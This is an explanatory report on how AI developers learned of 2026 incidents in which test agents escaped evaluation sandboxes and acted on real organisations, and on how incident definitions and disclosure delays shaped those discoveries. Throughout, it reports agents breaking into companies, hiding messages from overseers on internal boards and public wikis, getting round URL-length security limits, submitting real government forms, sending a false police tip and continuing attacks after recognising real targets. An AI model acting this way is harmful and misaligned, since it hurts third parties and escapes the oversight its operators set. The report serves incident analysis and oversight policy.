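# How AI developers learn of incidents at rival companies, and whether one company's disclosure should prompt audits at others

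## What counts as an AI incident, and who can see it

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Its rival Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and announced at the end of the month that its models had broken into three organizations, PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic had not noticed any of these break-ins when they happened. Whether a disclosure like OpenAI's should prompt every other developer to search its records depends on what they would look for and whether anyone else could find it first.

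### Agents, test runs and the records they leave

The models discussed here produce text. A developer turns one into an agent by connecting it to a harness, a program that carries out what the model writes. The harness runs a command, opens a web page or edits a file, then returns the result for the model to act on. This loop can go on for hours with little human supervision. To learn what an agent can do, developers give it sets of test tasks called evaluations. Each attempt at one task is an evaluation run.

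The break-ins of July 2026 happened during tests of hacking skill. Many such tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human security competitions. The tester sets up a computer with a deliberate weakness and hides a short secret string, the flag, on it. The agent has to break in and return the string, which a program then checks. Scoring takes little work because nobody has to read how the agent got the string, but a run in which the agent got onto somebody else's server can therefore be recorded as an ordinary pass or fail.

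Because the task is an attack, testers normally run it in a sandbox, an isolated group of virtual machines with no internet access or access only to approved addresses. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that its staff had meant to seal. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and an evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July, after it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the full extent of what the agents could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of the 122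 test runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating these events as the same, since different control failures need different repairs. It also notes that they all occurred in testing, under conditions that ordinary customers do not get.

An evaluation run leaves several records. The transcript contains the model's commands, their results, and any reasoning the model wrote down. Network logs list the connections the test machines opened, with times and addresses, and do not depend on what the model wrote about itself. Who keeps which record varies because developers build some evaluations themselves and buy others from evaluation vendors, which are outside firms that design the tasks or run the machines.

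### Control incidents, near misses and cybersecurity incidents

Three US agencies have published terms for what can go wrong in such a run: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency). Their joint document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the NSA lists under 16 October 2026, is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order told agencies to use it in place of the older term, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

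The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that breach the policies, controls or security measures the operator set "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight", as quoted in the National Law Review. These limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, a definition that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also reports. The definition does not require harm, and Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

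A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A breach therefore makes an event a control incident, whether or not it causes damage. If an agent sends an attack to an outside address and the firewall blocks it, the control has held and the event is probably a near miss. In one of AISI's runs, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. That still looks like a control incident, because the agent had already put pressure on a real person, and AISI had not opened internet access for that purpose.

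Other definitions cover different events. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI news, reserves "incident" for realised harm and "hazard" for plausible harm. Its *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), for example, does not count a government order as an incident because nobody had yet come to harm. By contrast, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes counting any event that weakens a claim in a "national security case", a document that developers would write before releasing a system. Under that rule, a surprising laboratory result could be an incident even if no agent had misbehaved.

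The older category is the cybersecurity incident. American law defines it, roughly, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security policy. The agencies say that a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. NIST had made a similar distinction in slides from May 2026, between AI as the "object" of an attack and AI as the "subject" of misuse or malfunction. The institute now plans to revise its existing handbook, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), and according to MeriTalk it may give each category its own part.

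An outsider who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that switches off its own monitoring causes a control incident, even if nothing outside the laboratory changes. The Hugging Face incident was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, and a control incident for OpenAI.

### The definitions applied to three cases

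In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research model had submitted a real government form when its task was to fill in a practice copy. The copy had failed to load, or the model had closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic did not name the agency, but a State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's public website and that the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August. Hoefer treats the form submission and the visa applications as a single episode and thinks it looks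 very much like a control incident.

That seems right. The operator had confined the task to a practice copy, and the model went outside it. A search for intrusions would have missed this, because no one had hacked the model and it had used a form that anyone can open, without hacking anything. Whether the case was "significant" is doubtful. Anthropic described the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal, while the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI safety, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". On the OECD's test, with no realised harm, the applications would be a hazard at most.

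An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as one to copy private files to an outside address, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. From outside, it may look just like an agent that departed from its mandate on its own. The agencies nevertheless treat the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it, and they treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The National Law Review describes the underlying question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction matters because filtering hostile text will not help against an agent that does so without encountering any.

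The Mitiga executive in TechRadar considers the exclusion a blind spot because it leaves out events that a victim would want to know about. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity-security products, raises a more practical objection in a sponsored article that Lebanon24 relayed in *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. He argues that at the moment of an incident, investigators often do not know what the agent was trying to do; they have an account, its permissions and a list of actions. If so, nobody can apply the definition until someone has read the transcript and looked for a hostile instruction.

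The break-ins by Anthropic's models are harder to classify. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines were connected to the internet. A model that attacked a company under those conditions could be described as following its operator's instruction to attack the target of the exercise, or as doing something nobody at Anthropic had asked it to do. The agencies' wording does not settle which description counts. It is also unclear what control the model breached, since the test was not isolated from the internet.

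Still, two parts of the guidance favour counting such a case. Breaking an implicit limit is enough, and any test of this kind implies that the model should attack only the machines in the exercise. The agencies' examples of control incidents also include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, so a tester's mistake does not excuse everything that follows from it. The judgement would depend largely on the transcript. The model exceeded its mandate if its written reasoning mentions signs that the target was real and it continued the attack anyway. If it could plausibly have believed throughout that it was in a simulation, the people who configured the test are mainly responsible. According to TechRadar, Anthropic put most of the blame on the harness and on operational failures.

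### Where "uninstructed" is hard to apply

Read literally, the word covers almost everything an agent does, because people give agents a goal and don't dictate most of the steps. During one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. The operator had asked for the calculation but not for it to be done that way. Eurasia Review illustrates the general point with a purchasing agent, which may have permission to compare offers but not to place an order.

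Whether such cases count as incidents depends on the limit involved, and some limits are written down more clearly than others. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was explicitly told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The agencies' definition doesn't require intent, so an honest mistake like this can qualify. The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive. The tip broke only an implicit rule against sending invented evidence to the police, which few people would dispute but which a reviewer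 has to supply.

For less dramatic cases, it is instead unclear what counts as "significant". Anthropic had limited the length of URLs that some of its web-fetching tools would accept, partly to defend against injection attacks. Several Claude models got round this security measure by using free link-shortening services, with no apparent victim. One reviewer might log this as a control incident, another as a near miss, and a third as a bug.

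These ambiguities affect any comparison between companies. A developer that gives its agents narrow instructions sets more limits for them to breach than one that gives loose instructions, so it may report more incidents for the same behaviour. There is also no agreed unit for counting incidents, so the visa applications could count as one or twenty. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the true number, by his own tally, at more than 80. Neither figure is a rate or a basis for ranking the four companies.

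### Who holds the evidence

Usually only the developer has the transcripts. It also has the model, the intermediate versions from training, and the record of actions that the harness blocked, all of which the agencies want it to preserve for an investigation. Only this material can show what the agent's instructions were, and therefore whether an action was uninstructed. Anthropic found most of the cases it reported in October through "a review of transcripts that we began in July", as quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). Developers cannot easily recreate a lost transcript, because a model may behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this difficulty.

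Transcripts record what the agent sent and what it received, but not what happened on the systems it contacted. An evaluation vendor that runs the test machines can fill part of this gap with its environment logs, which show how it configured the network and which outside addresses the machines contacted. These logs could reveal that a supposedly offline machine was online. But without the developer's instructions to the model, the vendor may be unable to tell forbidden traffic from traffic that the test allowed.

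The victim sees effects such as logins, altered files, database queries or a new entry in a form. According to a TechRadar article, these records are valuable because the receiving system writes them, not the agent, so they can be used to check the agent's own account. But they seldom identify the sender as an AI model, let alone as a particular company's model in a test. On 18 July, the Philadelphia police received a tip with the name and contact fields blank, and their filter marked it as spam. Nothing in that record pointed to Anthropic, which did not tell the police until October.

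Victims also discard their logs, which organisations typically keep for about 90 days, according to TechRadar. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm another. A developer that finds an old break-in in its transcripts may therefore contact the victim after the victim's logs have been deleted. Keeping everything for longer also has a drawback. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that stored prompts and outputs may contain sensitive information.

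A rival developer cannot read another company's transcripts or a victim's server logs, so it learns of an incident only when someone who can read them tells it or tells the public. A vendor that serves both companies might know more, and could tell the rival if its contracts allow it. The rival does have an archive of its own agents' runs, which no outsider can search without its consent.

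## How an incident at one company comes to be known at others

Between July and October 2026, developers learned of misbehaving agents at rival companies from victims, a government evaluator, journalists and volunteers, and a firm that ran tests for several developers. Most of this news was already public when it reached a rival. The evaluator and the testing firm could also pass it on privately, because each was working with more than one developer.

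### A victim that could not name the intruder

Hugging Face's security staff and their AI agents detected and stopped the break-in on the company's systems, and they were already reconstructing it when OpenAI's team made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first account. Hugging Face had tried to use Anthropic's Claude models for its defence, but they refused because their safety filters did not distinguish between studying an attack and launching one, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* Hugging Face instead investigated with GLM 5.2, an open-source model, as it explained in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026).

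OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face, a major host of AI models, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an AI agent, but did not know whose. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it said so publicly the next day, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Hugging Face had unusually little evidence of who was behind the intrusion. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, so some of their actions would have looked like those of legitimate users. They also relayed traffic through an account on another company's service, so the addresses in a victim's logs might not lead back to OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had kept internal. Outsiders therefore had no samples of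 that model's work to compare with the intruder's. Because OpenAI was running the agents itself, investigators also had no customer account to trace.

Only OpenAI could supply these missing details. On 21 July it named GPT‑5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source. A week later it said that the unreleased model was a research prototype, never meant for the public, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Officials at Modal, a New York company, confirmed that it was one of the four companies affected.

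Sometimes an outsider stops an agent without the incident becoming known. One of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry during a test, and the registry's automated defences removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic identified the upload as its model's work only when it reviewed its transcripts in July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The registry presumably saw this as one malicious upload among many, and it had no particular reason to alert an AI developer.

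Rivals learned of the Hugging Face case through public posts. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, the agent was unidentified, and any developer that ran hacking tests could have asked whether it was its own. Anthropic began its review a week later, on 23 July, and credits OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier with prompting it. From that disclosure, rivals learned that the agent had come from a developer's own test and had got out of an environment meant to be sealed. This is one company's behaviour in one week, but it suggests that an anonymous intrusion gives rivals less reason to search than an incident with a known source.

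### When OpenAI realised

Reuters reported that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had contained the hack, contacted the FBI and gone public. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, OpenAI said this account had inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were. OpenAI's post of 21 July gives a different impression. After describing how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

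OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in early August. He said staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). The agents had exchanged notes on a hidden internal message board through May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff noticed that escape and cleaned up the compromised system, but the agents got out again two days later.

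Dalton's account may explain the disagreement. If the security team found the first escape internally and learned of the second from Hugging Face, OpenAI's sentence is partly true, although a reader would naturally take it to refer to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said that it meant the first escape. Its engineer's talk and the date of 20 July in its own technical report both support Reuters on the order of events. If Hugging Face had not detected the second escape, OpenAI would have had to find it in its own records, and it is unknown how soon it would have done so.

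### A government evaluator with several developers' models

AISI discovered its incident through its own network monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team was reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour it had ended all the runs and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

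The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises, and tried seven models on them. After the alert, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading, and found the 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

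These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the two developers, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In one of these later runs, Sol picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

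Two people outside AISI also noticed something wrong. The maintainer of the open-source project had already publicly challenged the agent's code while the agent was still running, and another member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Neither had an obvious way of knowing that a government laboratory was behind it. AISI became suspicious because of the network traffic and found the code only when it reviewed the agent's activity.

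AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and OpenAI published its account the next day. OpenAI learned about its own model and a rival's from the same source. Its post attributed the remaining actions to models from "another lab", whereas AISI named Anthropic. An evaluator that tests several models on the same task can also tell a developer whether the same thing happened with a competitor's model, which the developer normally can't learn from a victim or from its own archive.

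An alarm from AISI's general security monitoring led to this discovery, which did not depend on OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier. The institute admits that it had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, and that such monitoring could have blocked the behaviour sooner. The agents had been active since 25 July. AISI has since begun to audit its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

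### Journalists and volunteer investigators

Outsiders without access to transcripts can still find what an agent leaves on public websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a Reuters report, which drew on six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on ten websites in addition to a German wiki involved in an earlier case. Many of the ten were wiki-style sites, where a visitor can edit a page or leave a comment that the next visitor will see. They included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The agents left something closer to spam and did not hack the sites, but their evaluation instructions did not allow what they did.

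OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritizing its review of agent activity by effect on third parties and severity, and that it was also looking at lower-severity abuse such as spam. This is a reasonable use of investigators' time, but it makes outsiders likely to find minor cases first. A message on a chemistry teacher's wiki, for example, is public as soon as an agent posts it, but the company reviews it late. Minor cases can still matter to a rival. If one company's agents pass messages through public pages, a competitor can search its own transcripts for the same behavior, even if no one was harmed.

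Identifying the model behind such traces is harder. Transluce, an AI research organisation, publishes accounts of agent activity on the public internet, some of them by volunteers. Its *Incident Investigations* includes a case from 14 October 2026 in which agents seemed to be searching five archives of historical newspapers through a web-scanning service. The model and its operator were both unknown, so no developer can tell from that entry alone whether to look for the behaviour in its own records. Another entry of the same date names MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5, which had tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and to get past checks for automated visitors during runs of public benchmarks. The investigators could not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded.

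Knowing which model was used is not enough to identify who ran it. GLM 5.2 is openly available, as Hugging Face's use of it shows, so a university or a hobbyist could have started those runs. In that case, the model's developer might have no transcripts of them and nothing to audit.

Journalists also get news from inside companies. On 31 July, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's investigation had uncovered further escapes by its agents. One of them said that these were limited and that none of the agents was thought to have left OpenAI's network. A rival that read the story learned that the Hugging Face case was not OpenAI's only failure of containment. Reuters could not establish how many other escapes there had been, or when and how they happened, so a leak like this may prompt a rival to search but gives it little guidance on where to look.

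### Public bodies

A government department or police force that suffers an intrusion could publish the incident before the developer does, and usually has no contract with the developer that prevents this. But it has to notice the incident first. The Philadelphia police had not noticed anything when Anthropic told them about the false tip.

After Anthropic published, a State Department spokesman said publicly that there were 20 visa applications, when it had looked like there was only one stray form. The higher figure is a better lead for another developer whose agents practise on copies of official websites.

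### One vendor and four developers

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests models before release to see how well they can carry out cyberattacks. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular confirmed on 18 September 2026 that the break-ins disclosed by all four companies were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

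Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the vendor's account. One of Irregular's tests measured whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a company's production database. Irregular invented a name for the company and gave the model the internal addresses of the simulated target. It normally checks that such names don't belong to real businesses, but it missed a little-known web domain with the same name. The machines also had internet access that Irregular had not intended to provide. The models stayed in the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they attacked the real domain.

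The developers' descriptions fit this account. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI's model exploited a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta's model did much the same. Google's Gemini got into one company for the same reason, and in two further runs it found login details for other companies in public code repositories and used them. Irregular says that several models targeted the domain and that this incident involved "a few" of its customers. Models from as many as four developers may therefore have broken into the same small organisation.

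#### Why the vendor could see more, and why it saw so little

Irregular held records from tests of several companies' models, which makes rare incidents easier to find. It estimates the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that had bought 3,000 runs would have a 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000, or about 26%, chance of having at least one incident among them. For a vendor that can search 12,000 runs from four such customers, the chance is about 70%. These figures are only illustrative, because the break-ins clustered in particular scenarios. But a developer can search all its own runs, find nothing and still be using a faulty test that has already caused an incident with a competitor's model.

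Irregular failed to notice the break-ins for months. Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April, and Google dates its three to May. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour that the test requires. A monitor has to know which targets belong to the test. The break-ins also tended to come late, often after hundreds of steps, and Irregular typically has to deliver its results within 48 to 72 hours.

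These difficulties don't explain everything, because a tester can check before the first run whether a supposedly offline machine can reach the internet. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents, and says both companies should have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

#### Did Anthropic's notice set off the others?

Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular on Monday 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. Anthropic's message probably caused Irregular to search its logs and warn its other customers, but neither company says so outright.

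Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until Anthropic found it in its own review. Irregular says that it disabled the test and reviewed all the relevant logs "after working with one of our customers on the issue". It does not name the customer, but it says that a customer first disclosed the issue on 30 July, the day Anthropic published. If both accounts are accurate, Irregular could not have told OpenAI, Meta or Google about the connection before Anthropic's review began on 23 July.

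Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a Guardian report, gives another version of events, in which Irregular notified Google after discovering that OpenAI's model had entered Hugging Face's systems. Irregular may have started checking on its own after OpenAI's announcement. But Antena 3 also places Irregular at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI says happened in an internal evaluation and was separate from the Irregular case. That error makes the article weak evidence of what prompted Irregular to notify Google.

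The exact dates for Meta and Google could settle the question, but Irregular has given only "late July". A notice before 27 July would rule out Anthropic's formal message as the trigger, but not Anthropic's review, because Anthropic and Irregular worked together on the review and may have been in contact before the formal message. The dates for OpenAI are consistent with Anthropic having prompted the notice.

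If the inference is correct, the news eventually came back to OpenAI. Hugging Face's detection led OpenAI to identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic's findings led Irregular to search its own. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular told OpenAI about another break-in by one of OpenAI's models.

#### What "one issue" means

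Irregular describes the issue as having originated in a single evaluation scenario. That fits the cases in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, the model uploaded the malicious package. In another, it failed to reach its intended target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into an unrelated company. The shared name played no part in either. All three incidents had the internet connection in common, so "one issue" is accurate only if it refers to that connection rather than to the shared name.

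Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four laboratories separately losing control of their models would be evidence of what models can do, while one badly configured test environment is a matter of supplier management. She is right that the four disclosures are not four independent failures of containment. Anyone who counts them that way will overestimate how often test environments fail.

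The contrast leaves out what the models did once they were online. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The supplier's mistake gave each model the opportunity, but a developer can learn how its own model responded only from that model's transcripts. Irregular thinks the incident shows little of note about any particular model, because the real domain had weak security and most frontier models could have broken into it. But that argument is about skill and leaves open whether the model should have continued.

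#### Who knew, and when the public did

The table gives dates only for the Irregular case. The dates for the Hugging Face break-in and the AISI incident, which also involved OpenAI's models, appear above.

| Developer | Private notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found its incidents on 24 July; notified Irregular on 27 July (Anthropic) | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular (OpenAI) | 4 August |
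| Meta | Late July, from Irregular (The Business Times) | By 10 August (The Philadelphia Inquirer) |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular (The Business Times) | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report |

According to Constantin's headline, Irregular told all four laboratories, but Anthropic says that it told Irregular. Anthropic published six days after it found the incidents, and OpenAI published six days after Irregular notified it. Google took about seven weeks from late July to confirm its incidents, and did so only when the newspaper already had the story. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had decided that public disclosure was unnecessary because the break-ins had not harmed the companies concerned, and it did not regard them as misalignment because the model had stopped. Google says it made sure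 the three companies knew and also notified authorities.

In the meantime, what a developer knew depended on whether it was a customer of Irregular. By 4 August, Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories. Mercer (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit by Same Evaluation*, that the company would not say publicly whether more laboratories were affected. Irregular later said it had already informed Google by then. From 30 July, a developer that bought its tests elsewhere could read about the fault in Anthropic's post, but it couldn't know how many companies' models had run into it.

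Irregular says it delayed its report out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes. The summary says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down the report says the timing allowed for "some of the relevant parties". Readers could not tell whether another customer had yet to be named. Waiting protects the vendor's relationship with its customers, who might otherwise hire a more discreet vendor. It also means that the slowest customer can determine when everyone else learns how widespread a fault was.

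### A second vendor: Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026 agents from another outside evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events, all involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which the agents obtained no private data. As with Hugging Face in July, the affected organisation published the report, but this time it could name a company connected with the agents. Other customers of Trajectory Labs, if it has any, could therefore ask the firm whether their own models had been involved.

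The events occurred during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Irregular's tests had measured hacking skill, and Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that copied the scope of that review would not look at alignment tests. Irregular's repairs would not have helped Epoch either, because they applied to Irregular's own environments. By October, more than two months after the summer's break-ins became public, agents in an outside evaluation were again acting against a real organisation's website.

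## Self-reported and externally discovered failures

An incident is self-reported if the developer responsible was the first to publish it, and externally discovered if someone outside that company was the first to recognise it. It can be both if an outsider recognises the failure and the developer is the first to publish it. Epoch AI both noticed the agents on its website and published the account of them, but in several other cases from 2026, one party found the failure and another announced it.

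### Who found it and who published it

| | The developer published first | Someone else published first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer found it | Anthropic's three break-ins, announced in July; the false tip to the Philadelphia police | OpenAI's further escapes, which Reuters reported from unnamed sources on 31 July |
| Someone else found it | The break-in by an OpenAI model during Irregular's test | The intrusion at Hugging Face; Google's break-ins; the agents on Epoch AI's website |

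Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion into its systems, so that part of the case belongs in the bottom right. OpenAI then reported that it was responsible. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since nobody else could have named the agents' owner, but its announcement is no evidence that it would have found the intrusion without help.

Google confirmed its break-ins only when the Wall Street Journal already had the story. Counting that confirmation as a self-report would overstate how readily developers disclose their own failures.

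The table is harder to apply when an outside organisation runs the agents. AISI ran the agents in its own test, noticed what they were doing and published its report on 4 August, the same day OpenAI published an account of its model's part. AISI was reporting itself if the tester was responsible for the agents, but reporting two developers if the companies that trained the models were responsible.

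The table also omits unpublished incidents. Google had decided not to publish its break-ins, so they appear in the table only because the newspaper reported them.

### Three delays

The time between an incident and its publication consists of three delays: until someone discovers the incident, until the developer notifies the affected party, and until somebody publishes an account. Two cases in which agents reached public bodies show how much the split between these delays can vary.

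One of Anthropic's models sent the false tip on 18 July. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered "various prior incidents" of this sort in late September. The tip was presumably among them, but the statement gives no separate date for its discovery. The Philadelphia police said on Friday 9 October that Anthropic had told them about the tip that week, and Anthropic published its report the same day.

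The other case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to public and non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during the review of past records that it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by e-mailing a public mailbox. The breach was public knowledge by 13 October, when a Singaporean minister called on AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.

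The table compares these cases with the three break-ins Anthropic announced in July. It treats "late September" as 21 to 30 September and gives a range where only the month or week is known.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to notification | Notification to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip, Philadelphia | 65–74 days | 5–18 days | 0–4 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | At most 33 days |
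| Anthropic's first three cases | 85–114 days for the earliest, in April | 3 days | 3 days |

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so faster notification would have saved at most two and a half weeks. Most of the delay after the April break-in also came before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations within three days of finding the incidents, but by then the earliest was about three months old, and the victim's logs might already have been gone. One reason for the long wait is that Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

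OpenAI's handling of the Medicare case is harder to excuse, because the company knew about the breach for at least ten days, and possibly for almost six weeks, before it wrote to the government. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told journalists that the company should have been much faster. He said that OpenAI now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline, so the company still decides when it is confident enough to report. He added that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear at once. A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning immediately and the analysis later.

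The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that existing and proposed duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A strict deadline would therefore have shortened OpenAI's delay in August and September but not affected the weeks before. Such a deadline could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the law also required them to search.

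It can also be difficult to say when a company "knew" about an incident. In a letter of September 2026, the US congressman Greg Casar cites an admission in OpenAI's technical report that an internal team had seen the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that nobody escalated it. The team had evidence of a problem almost two months before the company connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. If discovery means recognising an incident, the late-May observation probably does not count. But if a company counts its delay only from the day senior staff understood what had happened, it will appear to have responded faster than it did.

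### What each kind of report can show

A developer that reports its own failures can draw on transcripts. The Philadelphia police had only an anonymous form, but Anthropic could trace the form to a model in an automated test and check what the model's instructions had allowed.

The developer also chooses which transcripts to release and how to describe the rest. Anthropic has published the transcript of one of its first three cases, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. It said in July that it was withholding the other two to protect the organisations affected. This is a legitimate reason, but outsiders must therefore rely on Anthropic's description of the case it considered most serious in its impact, in which Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials and customer data.

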